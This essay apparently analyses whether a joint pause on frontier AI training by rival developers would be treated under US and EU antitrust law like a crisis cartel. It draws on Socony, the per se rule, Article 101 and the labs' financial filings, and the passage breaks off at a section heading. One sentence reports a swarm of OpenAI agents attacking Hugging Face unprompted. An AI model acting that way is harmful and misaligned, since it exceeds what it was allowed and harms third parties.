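# Does a joint safety halt on frontier AI training differ legally from a crisis cartel?

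## What is a crisis cartel, and what would a joint training halt be?

Under competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, rival firms are supposed to decide separately what to charge, how much to make and what to develop next. A cartel is a group of rivals that makes some of these decisions together. Most cartels exist to raise profits in ordinary times. A crisis cartel is an agreement among competitors to cut capacity, output or price competition during a slump or lasting overcapacity, and its members usually defend it as a rescue. Some legislatures have accepted that defense, but courts in the United States and the European Union seldom have. Japan, for example, permitted "depression cartels" by statute from 1953 to 1999.

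In 2026 the companies that build the most capable AI models began to discuss publicly an arrangement that resembles a crisis cartel in outline. A joint training halt ("halt") is an agreement among rival AI developers to stop or limit training their most capable models for a time. Training is the computing process that gives a model its abilities. Supporters of a halt fear that a future model could escape human control, or help someone mount a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Much of that danger is third-party risk, meaning possible harm to people who neither make nor buy the product. Defenders of a halt can argue that the aim of preventing these harms distinguishes it legally from a crisis cartel, and that it would limit training rather than sales, and only temporarily.

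### Four cement makers

Suppose four firms supply a region with cement. Each can make 1 million tonnes a year and has fixed costs of €12 million a year, plus €30 for every tonne it makes. Building work collapses, and demand falls to 2.4 million tonnes a year, while the firms can make 4 million. A firm with idle kilns gains from any order above €30 a tonne, so the four undercut one another until the price reaches €40. If each sells 600,000 tonnes, it earns €6 million over its running costs but loses €6 million after fixed costs.

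One of the owners ought to close a plant, but each would prefer that another did it. So the four meet and agree that none will make more than 500,000 tonnes until construction recovers. Supply drops to 2 million tonnes, customers bid the price up to €55, and each firm turns its loss into a profit of €500,000. Builders pay €15 more a tonne and go without 400,000 tonnes they would have bought at the old price. Any of the four firms could earn more by secretly restarting a kiln while the others hold back, so the agreement also needs a way to check each firm's output.

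Each firm could have cut its output alone without breaking any law. The competition-law problem is the meeting, where they replaced four separate decisions with one. The owners may sincerely want to save jobs and intend the cap to last only two bad years. But the US Supreme Court gave no weight to comparable motives in *Socony* (1940), an oil company case, and the EU's Court of Justice was also strict in *BIDS* (2008) about Irish beef processors' plan to cut capacity together.

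### What a halt would restrain

A halt would leave current products on the market. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that the companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do today. In the cement example, the equivalent would be for the four firms to keep every kiln running but agree to put off developing a better cement.

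The earliest of the 2026 proposals from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and its chief executive is also the closest to a halt in this sense. *When AI builds itself*, a June essay from the company's research institute, concerns recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can design and develop its own successor without human help. The essay reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, and it treats full self-improvement as possible but not inevitable. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote the essay, think the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development (work on the most capable models). They expect Anthropic would pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

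They also say that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, to agree to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others had stopped. The terms would have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The cement makers' problem with the relit kiln would arise here too, because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a laboratory that kept training in secret could take the lead.

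In an older proposal, *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett suggested that developers test frontier models for dangerous abilities and pause when a model fails. The lawyer Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, summarizes the remaining steps: other developers are notified and pause work on similar models, researchers investigate and reduce the danger, and work resumes once the model meets agreed safety thresholds.

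Two later documents ask for less. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement from 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, requests US government support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. It asks no company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for a slower pace of improvement but insisted that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His two reasons were that AI was speeding up its own development and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to.

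Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Third, governments would seek terms with authoritarian states, which could go as far as a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. The second step is the one that matters for competition law, and Amodei concedes that some useful forms of it are "legally challenging" and need government support. In a footnote that the law firm Holland & Knight quotes, he names government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. The firm says such coordination might limit the computing power used for training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI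 to improve AI.

The second essay followed on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, separates proposed legislation from what Anthropic does voluntarily, and the separation turns out to be legally useful. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the detail of the five principles for a statute:

- Companies would assess risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as at release.
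- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or an internal use.
- All frontier companies would admit embedded evaluators.
- For an initial 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, a much more capable model could not help to advance the next frontier models, except in safety work.
- Regulators would block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safety improvements. He prefers this to a cap on computing power.

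Anthropic's own measures are smaller. It delayed its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it also pledged not to use a new frontier model for 14 days on research that would make future models more capable, a passage that Häggström (2026) quotes with some scorn in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes the second essay as calling a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might develop more powerful AI first.

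The 60- to 90-day wait would be imposed by statute rather than by agreement, and it would bar one use of a finished model, which is not strictly a stop to training. If rival laboratories adopted the same wait by contract, though, they would be limiting how fast each could develop its next product, and the legal questions would be close to those a full halt raises.

### Pausing alone, pausing by agreement, pausing under a law

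Competition law treats a pause very differently according to who decides on it.

When a company pauses alone, there is normally no agreement to examine under antitrust law. Anthropic did this when it postponed a training run, and 80,000 Hours describes OpenAI holding its largest run for a few weeks while it tightened security. Felstead sees little antitrust concern in purely voluntary pausing, even where each laboratory acts under public pressure. He also accepts Anthropic's view that such a pause achieves little, because it mostly changes which company is ahead.

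The category has no sharp edge, however, because an agreement needs no signature. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all of them as addressees and demanded the same terms. The distributors complied, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy because each had joined a scheme that it knew depended on the others. European law goes a little further and also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement. A public promise to pause if rivals pause therefore carries some legal risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed the September essay's call within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised its direction. These statements don't limit anyone's training, but if the same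 companies then delayed their next runs by the same number of weeks, a plaintiff would have some evidence of an agreement.

An agreed pause leaves no such doubt, because direct competitors promise one another to hold back, and each promise is worth making only if the others make it too. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause hold, namely commitment, notice, verification and penalties for defection, would also be evidence that competitors had made an agreement and of its terms. He considers a version in which each laboratory signs only with a common auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. He thinks this version is easier to defend, but one firm's failed test would still restrict another firm's output.

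Under a mandated pause, the legislature makes the decision. Felstead argues that if a statute obliged developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying a binding law is not a conspiracy. EU law reaches a similar result where legislation compels the conduct and leaves firms no discretion. Rivals may also lobby together for such a law. The Supreme Court has protected joint petitioning of government since *Noerr* (1961), even when the petitioners hope to hurt a competitor. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that Anthropic's proposals would burden newcomers and entrench large incumbents, and David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan. Both may be right about the politics, but much of the loose talk of cartels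 overlooks that a statute favouring incumbents is not an agreement between competitors.

Government encouragement falls well short of a mandate. On 29 September the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to "self-police". If such an accord came to include limits on training, those limits would depend on the signatories' consent. A waiver would leave the agreement in place but exempt it from punishment. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reads the September essay as a request for such a waiver, so that rival laboratories could discuss joint limits. A promise from federal enforcers not to sue would protect the laboratories less, since private plaintiffs and, as Felstead notes, state attorneys general could still sue. An American waiver also would not bind the European Commission.

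Seen this way, the November essay mostly avoids antitrust risk, because it proposes a pause of 60 to 90 days required by statute and one of 14 days by Anthropic alone. It argues that "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (reproduced in Ya Libnan). But in September its author had also written that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" while legislation is pending, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* records. Given that position and the time legislation takes, the case to test is a pause agreed between companies.

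### The legal tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US antitrust statute of 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, these words would forbid an ordinary partnership. Holland & Knight explain that the Supreme Court therefore reads them to cover only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must show that there is an agreement and that it restrains trade unreasonably.

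The second showing is automatic for some agreements. Under the per se rule, a court condemns them without asking about their effects or reasons. The rule covers price fixing and, ordinarily, limits on output. Felstead quotes the Supreme Court's explanation in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high" that a full inquiry is not worth holding.

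Courts judge most other agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The plaintiff must first show a substantial harm. The defendant then explains how the restraint helps competition, and the plaintiff may reply that a less restrictive arrangement would achieve the same benefit. Wider benefits to the world don't count. Felstead doubts that safety would count as a benefit to competition, since the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's safety argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978).

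The equivalent provision in the European Union is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 101(1) prohibits agreements and concerted practices between businesses that may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition. A restriction by object is an agreement so harmful by nature that EU law prohibits it without proof of its effects, unless it qualifies for exemption. Courts identify such agreements by examining their terms, aims, and legal and economic context. For other agreements, the authority or claimant must prove the effects on the market.

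Firms that rely on the exemption in Article 101(3) must prove four things. The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. Every restriction must be indispensable to achieving that benefit. The agreement must not give the firms the power to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

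In the United States, firms can no longer justify an agreement once a court finds it illegal per se. In Europe, a restriction by object can still qualify for an exemption in theory, although firms that have agreed to cut output rarely get one.

### Category before excuse

In both systems, the court begins with characterization, which means deciding which legal category an agreement falls into and therefore which test applies. It hears justifications only after that, and in a per se case it hears none.

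The cement makers' cap on output is a naked restraint, a limit on competition that serves no wider joint activity. Suppose two of them build a research kiln together and promise not to run competing research while the project lasts. That promise also limits competition, but it may be an ancillary restraint, one that is subordinate to a lawful joint activity and reasonably necessary to it. If it is, an American court would judge it under the rule of reason.

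A joint halt could be described as rivals agreeing not to develop a better product for six months, or as rivals running a common safety testing programme and holding back the models that fail. The same documents might support both descriptions. Holland & Knight expect the form of the agreement to matter considerably, and contrast a promise to "collectively slow capability development" with joint investment in safety research in which each firm keeps its own timetable. The joint research is legally safer largely because it doesn't include a halt. Felstead thinks a formal pausing agreement risks per se treatment as a naked limit on output, though he allows that a court might be more lenient towards monitored pauses triggered by a failed test. These are lawyers' forecasts, and the first lawsuit on the subject, the Buist case, dates only from 2026.

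An agreement that escapes the per se rule can still be illegal. In *Board of Regents*, the Supreme Court found that a plan for televising college football limited output, but declined to apply the per se rule because a sports league cannot exist unless the teams agree on some things. It then examined the plan under the rule of reason and struck it down.

The danger of advanced AI is therefore an awkward opening argument for a developer's lawyer, because it may be real and still be irrelevant to the question before the court. The lawyer can use it as evidence of what kind of agreement the halt is, or later as a reason to excuse that agreement. The halt's limit to training and its short duration also matter at particular stages of the legal analysis.

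| Claimed difference | What defenders of a halt can say | Where it could matter in US law | Where it could matter in EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | The firms want to protect outsiders from catastrophe, and a crisis cartel wants to restore its members' profits. | At characterization, if the motive helps to show that the halt is not a naked restraint. After that, only under the rule of reason, and only if the court accepts lower third-party risk as a benefit to competition. | In deciding whether the halt is a restriction by object, since the court looks at aims and setting. After that, under Article 101(3), if safety counts as progress and consumers receive a fair share of it. |
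| Thing restrained | The halt stops the training of future models and leaves sales of existing ones alone. | At characterization: is a limit on development a limit on output, and so subject to the per se rule? | Under Article 101(1), whose own list of examples includes limits on "technical development", and then in deciding whether the restriction is one by object. |
| Duration | The halt ends after a fixed time or once the models meet a safety condition. | Nowhere under the per se rule. Under the rule of reason, in measuring the harm and in asking whether a less restrictive arrangement would do. | In proving effects under Article 101(1), if the halt is not a restriction by object, and in the test of indispensability under Article 101(3). |

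## Do the companies' interests in a halt differ from those behind a crisis cartel?

A crisis cartel can rescue its members only by making customers pay more, while a halt could reduce the danger to outsiders even if every AI laboratory lost money by it. Defenders of a halt start with motive, arguing that laboratories would hold back to protect outsiders, whereas cement makers do so for their own profit. That distinction is not entirely secure, because cement makers can mean well and a laboratory may earn more by pausing than by racing. The published figures conflict on whether laboratories would lose money.

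### How each arrangement pays its members

Each of the four cement makers improved its result by €6.5 million. Each lost €1 million by giving up 100,000 tonnes on which it had been earning €10 a tonne over running costs, but gained €7.5 million by earning €15 a tonne more on the 500,000 tonnes it still sold. The builders who bought the cement paid for the entire improvement through the higher price. If the price had stayed at €40, the cap would have increased each firm's loss from €6 million to €7 million.

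Companies could keep selling their existing models during a halt, so any gain would come first from lower spending. Laboratories race partly because each fears that another will overtake it, and The American Conservative argues that pacing would let the current players trim their investment without that fear. A halt would also help whichever signatory is ahead by preserving a lead over the others that it might otherwise soon lose. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* notes that no paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long.

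A halt might also keep prices higher. According to figures from the research firm Morningstar cited by TechCentral.ie, the price of a given amount of AI text processing at constant quality has fallen 97% since the end of 2024. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, and OpenAI cut one flagship model's price by 80% in July. If new models drive some of these cuts, a halt would slow the decline in prices, and customers would pay for it much as the builders did.

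### Two identical laboratories

Suppose two identical laboratories are racing to train frontier models. Each spends $10 billion a year and earns $15 billion in revenue, for a profit of $5 billion. Under a joint halt, each spends only $2 billion. If customers keep paying for the existing models and revenue slips to $14 billion, profit rises to $12 billion. If customers lose interest or move to a developer outside the halt, and revenue falls to $5 billion, profit drops to $3 billion. The halt saves each laboratory $8 billion, so it raises profit as long as revenue falls by less than that. The contract could be identical in both cases, so whether a halt raises or lowers the companies' profits is an empirical question.

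If A stops alone, B soon has the better model, so A's revenue falls to 5 and B's rises to 24. A's profit is then 3 and B's is 14. Each laboratory therefore does better by racing, whether the other stops (14 against 12) or races (5 against 3), although both would prefer a joint halt at 12 each to a race at 5 each. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the industry's position in these terms.

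Companies are still just as tempted to cheat when a joint halt would lower profits to 3. Inspections and penalties in the contract are therefore weak evidence of why the parties signed it. The American Conservative compares mutual verification with the old railway cartels, which lobbied for published rates so that no member could secretly offer a discount. The comparison is fair as a description of how the agreements are enforced, but a laboratory that expected to lose money from a halt would want the same enforcement.

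### What the accounts suggest

The best evidence on real costs comes from Anthropic's stock-market listing. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, contains its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) and The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) set out the main figures, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) gives a later total for its computing contracts. The evidence on OpenAI is much thinner, because The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) relays what unnamed sources told Reuters, and the loss figure comes from an opinion column, Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

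| Figure | Amount | Source | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Prospectus, via Hindustan Times | High: a company is legally liable for false statements in a prospectus, though the October version was preliminary |
| Anthropic's operating loss, same period | $693 million | Prospectus, via Hindustan Times | High, and the better guide to the cost of running the business |
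| Anthropic's net loss, same period | $80.7 billion | Prospectus, via The Indian Express | Misleading here: $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge caused by the company's own rising value |
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs, same period | $8.95 billion | Prospectus, via The Indian Express | High, but it combines training with running Claude for customers |
| Anthropic's computing and infrastructure commitments | About $900.9 billion | Later filing, via NDTV Profit | The company's own total; narrower counts are far lower because some contracts are conditional or cancellable |
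| OpenAI's annualized revenue, October 2026 | $50 billion | Reuters' sources, via The Paypers | Moderate: what OpenAI reportedly told investors |
| OpenAI's expected loss for 2026 | About $14 billion | Townhall | Low: the column gives no source |

Anthropic appears financially healthy, unlike a distressed cement maker. Hindustan Times reports that it made its first operating profit, nearly $1 billion, in April to June. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a blog post by Mowshowitz (2026), puts its cash flow for the half-year at plus $3.9 billion. Before the filing, The American Conservative had explained the supposed cartel by saying that the companies are "not exactly profitable". That may still be true of OpenAI and Musk's xAI. But a halt can also be profitable for a healthy company, as in the example, where both laboratories start with a profit.

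A halt would save less than the headline costs imply. Anthropic must pay at least $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft over the coming years, largely regardless of how much computing it uses. If contracts oblige each laboratory in the example to pay 7 of its 10 even during a halt, the halt saves 3 instead of 8 and leaves the laboratory better off only if revenue stays above 12. The laboratories could recover some of the difference by using the idle chips to serve customers.

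TechCentral.ie reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's sales in the last quarter came from models less than six months old. Customers move to the newest model when there is one, so a company that paused alone would lose sales. If all the leading laboratories stopped together, many customers would have nothing newer to move to, except open models, which anyone can download and modify. These trail the closed models by about four months on average, according to the research institute Epoch AI. If their developers stayed outside the halt, open models might catch up within half a year, and at much lower prices.

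Shareholders could lose more from a halt than this year's sales. The offer price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* (2026). That is over 18 times its annualized revenue of about $81 billion, and investors pay that much only if they expect rapid growth. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan built on recursive self-improvement, without which the company says it would lose to its rivals. A halt would interrupt that plan. The Paypers values the seven co-founders' combined stake at roughly $150 billion, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost them about $15 billion on paper.

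On this evidence, a halt would probably cost Anthropic money if it left out the open-model developers and lasted more than a few months, but it could be profitable if it bound every serious competitor. The public figures for OpenAI are too poor to support a conclusion.

### The sceptics' case

Since at least October 2025, White House adviser David Sacks has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or bending regulation to its own advantage. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* quotes him describing a "strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing". Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks repeated the charge in August.

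Sacks made his fullest statement on 13 September, the day after Amodei's first essay, and Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints it. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and can slow down whenever they like. He told them to stop pretending that their motivation was "purely altruistic" and that antitrust law must be suspended "so you can form a cartel". He wrote that a serious cyberattack carried out with their products would expose them to huge liability claims, and that customers already prefer models that behave predictably.

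These two charges are hard to reconcile. A cartel is worth forming only where a firm that held back alone would lose by it, so if caution is already in each company's own interest, neither needs a cartel to be cautious. Sacks also suggested that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the two companies to agree not to build it, and Section 1 covers such agreements between competitors.

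The capture argument is stronger when it concerns legislation. Townhall's column on capture points out that audits are a fixed cost, which a large company can absorb easily and a start-up cannot, whereas liability grows with what a product does. The American Conservative adds a precedent from the Great Depression, when Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, promoted a plan for trade associations that would keep prices high and cover only firms with at least 50 employees. Unlike such a law, a private halt would bind only the firms that signed it. Newcomers could use the time to catch up, so incumbents would gain lasting protection only if a statute or some other pressure held the newcomers back too.

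Some non-conservatives are suspicious too. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, published in the Washington Monthly, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", though they also propose a way to structure safety talks.

Sceptics also point to the dates. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration for its share sale, and its essay on a possible global pause appeared on 4 June. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted the sequence and mentioned an old accusation of "doom marketing", in which a company advertises its product's power by warning of its dangers. Anthropic (2026) set the share price at $83 on 18 November, and Amodei's second essay followed 12 days later.

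The timing is weak evidence, because a critic could call a warning before the share sale advertising and a warning after it bad news withheld until investors had paid. Critics can also interpret OpenAI's decision not to list this year in more than one way. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Altman called a listing "ill-advised" for now, while The American Conservative suggests that growing losses explain the delay more than concern about safety does.

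### The case for sincerity

Conduct that costs a company money is better evidence of its interests than an essay. One example is Anthropic's delay in training its next model. In a post reproduced in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei says the purpose was "to improve its security and alignment" (alignment means making a model behave as its developers intend). The Indian Express, summarizing the prospectus, describes a delay of more than a month to protect the company's technology from theft. If these are the same delay, both explanations can be true, because a thief could use a stolen model dangerously and would also have taken Anthropic's most valuable asset. OpenAI's pause can also be read two ways. According to Axios, Altman said the Hugging Face attack forced it, but Sacks would call it good business.

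However, in February 2026 Anthropic removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy, according to the newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mowshowitz likewise concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators but won't slow down unilaterally. A laboratory would behave this way whether it was sincere about safety and feared being overtaken by a less careful one, or wanted the higher profits of a joint halt.

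The requests for binding law are harder for a sceptic to explain, because the blocking powers Amodei proposes would also apply to his own company. Ya Libnan reports that, on the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for shared limits that would require laboratories to prove their safeguards before crossing the next capability threshold. Cement makers who only wanted higher prices would not normally invite an official who could shut their kilns, though they might if they expected to influence that official. This is why critics ask whether METR, the evaluation group Amodei favours, is independent of Anthropic's investors and staff.

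Employees' statements provide some further support. *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition signed by employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, says that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one laboratory from slowing down alone. Ya Libnan reports that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. Many of these people own shares whose value depends on growth, so their warnings may run against their financial interest. But Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, which makes it less independent of management than it looks.

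### Why sincerity would make a poor test

Most of the people involved probably act from both conviction and commercial interest. Sacks himself has allowed that Anthropic may be acting from ideology rather than to shut out competitors, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a campaign group that shares his criticism. The American Conservative invokes the American alliance of bootleggers and Baptists, who both supported bans on selling alcohol. The Baptists did so from conviction and the bootleggers because the bans brought them customers, but one person at an AI company may have both kinds of motive.

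Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it is legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Its directors could truthfully testify that they approved a halt for safety and that they had considered its effect on profits. Neither that testimony nor the risk warnings in Anthropic's prospectus would settle which motive was decisive. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the warnings mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits by investors.

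A court applying a test of sincerity would also have to decide whose motive counts. Founders, employees, investors and directors may disagree within one company, and a halt needs several companies. Suppose three laboratories sign out of fear of catastrophe and a fourth signs because it is behind and wants time to catch up. All four have made the same agreement, with the same effect on customers, so it makes little sense to call it lawful for three of them and unlawful for the fourth. Companies would also adapt to the test by keeping minutes that record long discussions of catastrophe and leave out profit.

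A laboratory's motive can also change after it signs. One that joined out of fear might find three months later that it was making profits at an annual rate of 12 instead of 5, just as the members were due to vote on whether it was safe to resume training.

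## Why did the Supreme Court disregard the motive in the Socony oil case?

Motives can change after an agreement is signed, and American judges had already met a similar problem in price-fixing cases. A price that is fair when rivals agree on it can be unfair a year later, so the judges refused to ask whether the price was fair. *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) is a hard case for anyone who relies on good motives, because the oil companies could offer a respectable justification. Their industry was close to collapse, and federal officials wanted prices to rise. Justice William O. Douglas's opinion, printed in *United States Reports Volume 310* (1940), nevertheless upheld the convictions of twelve companies and five managers.

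### How the oil companies held up the price

In 1930 prospectors found the East Texas oil field, the largest discovered yet, and at one point crude oil sold for 10 or 15 cents a barrel. Texas limited production, but many producers ignored the limits and sold their illegal "hot oil" cheaply. Independent refiners that used legal crude could not match the price of gasoline made from hot oil. They had little storage, and a refinery that shut down risked losing its oil supply and its regular customers. So they kept running and sold the surplus, known in the trade as distress gasoline, at whatever price they could get.

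The independents sold their unwanted gasoline on the spot market, where buyers take delivery within days. By the prosecutors' count, spot sales made up less than 5% of the gasoline marketed in the Midwest. But trade journals published the spot price daily, and at least 80% of the major companies' contracts with wholesalers, known as jobbers, used it to set the contract price. Standard Oil of Indiana, whose retail prices other stations followed, set those prices by adding freight, taxes and 5.5 cents a gallon to the spot price. A few hundred rail tank cars of unwanted gasoline could therefore lower the price of most of the gasoline the majors sold in the region.

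In February 1935 a committee of the major companies agreed on a remedy, which the U.S. Supreme Court pieced together from more than 1,000 exhibits:

1. Each month the secretary of the refiners' trade association surveyed how much distress gasoline the independents would have. It was usually 600 to 800 tank cars.
2. At a monthly meeting, each major said how much it would buy and from which refiner. Most kept the same refiner, called a "dancing partner", from month to month.
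3. A subcommittee telephoned the companies that had not attended, and found buyers for any surplus that appeared between meetings.
4. The majors paid the "fair going market price". In the first three months a member of the subcommittee recommended a price several times, each time higher than the last.
5. The surplus went straight to the majors, so it no longer pulled down the spot price.

Buying began on 7 March. A second programme bought surplus gasoline from East Texas, which might otherwise have undercut the first. Between 4 March and 3 June, the Oklahoma spot price of regular gasoline rose from 4.375 to 5.625 cents a gallon. The average pre-tax pump price in 28 midwestern cities rose from 12.56 to 13.56 cents.

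The plan cost little compared with the sales it influenced. In 1935 the companies that went to trial bought roughly 64 million gallons of gasoline, about 17% of the 378 million gallons sold by 14 independent refiners. At five cents a gallon that cost about $3.2 million, and they could resell most of the gasoline. The defendants sold more than 900 million gallons to jobbers that year, so one extra cent a gallon was worth over $9 million, while the fine was $5,000 for each company.

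Nobody signed anything, and the record showed no penalty for refusing to buy. Yet Skelly Oil apparently gave up some of its pipeline profit to take part, and both Skelly and another company, Wadhams, kept buying gasoline they could not resell at the time. The Court took these sacrifices as a sign of a moral obligation to the other members, though such sacrifices can also suggest sincerity.

### Ruinous competition and friendly officials

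The companies argued that they had only removed an abuse. They said that desperate owners had been selling distress gasoline below cost, and that once this gasoline was gone, ordinary bargaining between refiners and jobbers restored a normal price. They also attributed the price increase to a new federal law against shipping hot oil between states, a 7% rise in gasoline consumption in 1935, and a general business recovery.

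The defendants' dealings with the government made their story more persuasive. Under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, a Depression measure, the Secretary of the Interior administered a code for the oil industry. He told an industry committee that its task was to "stabilize" the industry "upon a profitable basis". In July 1934 he authorized Charles Arnott, a vice-president of Socony-Vacuum, by letter to set up local committees against price wars. According to evidence the defendants offered, Arnott's lawyer advised him that the letter was not precisely an approval but was "for all practical purposes a complete protection".

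Arnott described the buying programmes to federal oil officials in March 1935. Their chairman asked whether the programmes broke the antitrust laws, and Arnott said he thought not. There was no evidence that anyone told him to stop. The defendants also offered to prove that in May the chairman asked him to do the same for refiners in Pennsylvania. But the Secretary had written in April that such agreements needed specific approval under the Act to be legal. The companies never obtained that approval, and they continued the programmes into 1936, after the Act had expired.

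The defendants conceded that they had no formal immunity, but they wanted the jury to hear this evidence when judging whether their purpose, and therefore the restraint, was reasonable. The trial judge told the jury that neither good intentions nor officials' knowledge would excuse the defendants. An appeals court ordered a new trial because of that instruction, and the government took the case to the Supreme Court.

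### Why Douglas would not weigh the defence

Douglas relied first on *Trenton Potteries* (1927), in which makers of about 82% of the country's vitreous pottery had agreed on prices. The U.S. Supreme Court had held in that case that an agreement giving rivals the power to set a reasonable price also lets them set an unreasonable one. To police such an agreement, judges would have to keep checking the price as conditions changed and choose between competing economic philosophies. In *Socony* the Court added that no public authority continuously supervises and readjusts a private scheme.

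He also thought the defence would excuse too many price fixers. They had pleaded ruinous competition throughout American history, and if courts accepted that plea, every price-fixing trial would become an inquiry into what prices ought to be. The cement makers could make the plea honestly, and their customers would still pay the higher price.

Paying the market price was no defense for the companies, because their steady buying at that price put a floor under it. Other forces had also pushed prices up, but the buying only had to contribute. The defendants pointed out that they had bought least while prices were rising and most while prices were falling, and Douglas replied that he would expect this pattern from people holding up a floor.

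The last reason was that the decision to legalize the programmes belonged to Congress, which had specified in the 1933 Act how companies might obtain immunity. If officials had merely "winked at" the buying, treating that as immunity would have let "virtual volunteers" make national policy. Douglas listed other statutes that lifted the antitrust ban for railway mergers, securities brokers and coal prices, and noted that Congress typically required designated public representatives to examine and approve the arrangement.

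Under this part of the opinion, if officials who welcomed the White House accord of September 2026 also privately welcomed a joint halt, their encouragement would protect the laboratories no better than Arnott's letter protected the oil companies, and possibly less if they put nothing in writing. An outside evaluator such as METR could verify a halt, but it is not a public body that Congress has empowered to approve one.

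### Footnote 59

A conspiracy to fix prices violates Section 1 even if its members lack the means to succeed and have done nothing beyond agreeing, according to footnote 59 of the opinion. A defendant therefore cannot escape liability by arguing that its group was too small to do any harm. The Supreme Court explained that the law bans such agreements because of their "actual or potential threat to the central nervous system of the economy". Market power matters for monopolization charges, which fall under a different section of the Act.

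The Court did not strictly need to go so far. It acknowledged in the footnote that prosecutors here had to prove an actual price increase in the Midwest, because the Wisconsin court had jurisdiction only through sales made there at the higher prices. But if a court applied the footnote to a halt, the laboratories could not defend themselves by arguing that open-model developers would keep training and might soon catch up. The agreement could also be illegal on the day they signed it, before anyone had postponed a training run.

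### The coal agency the Court had allowed

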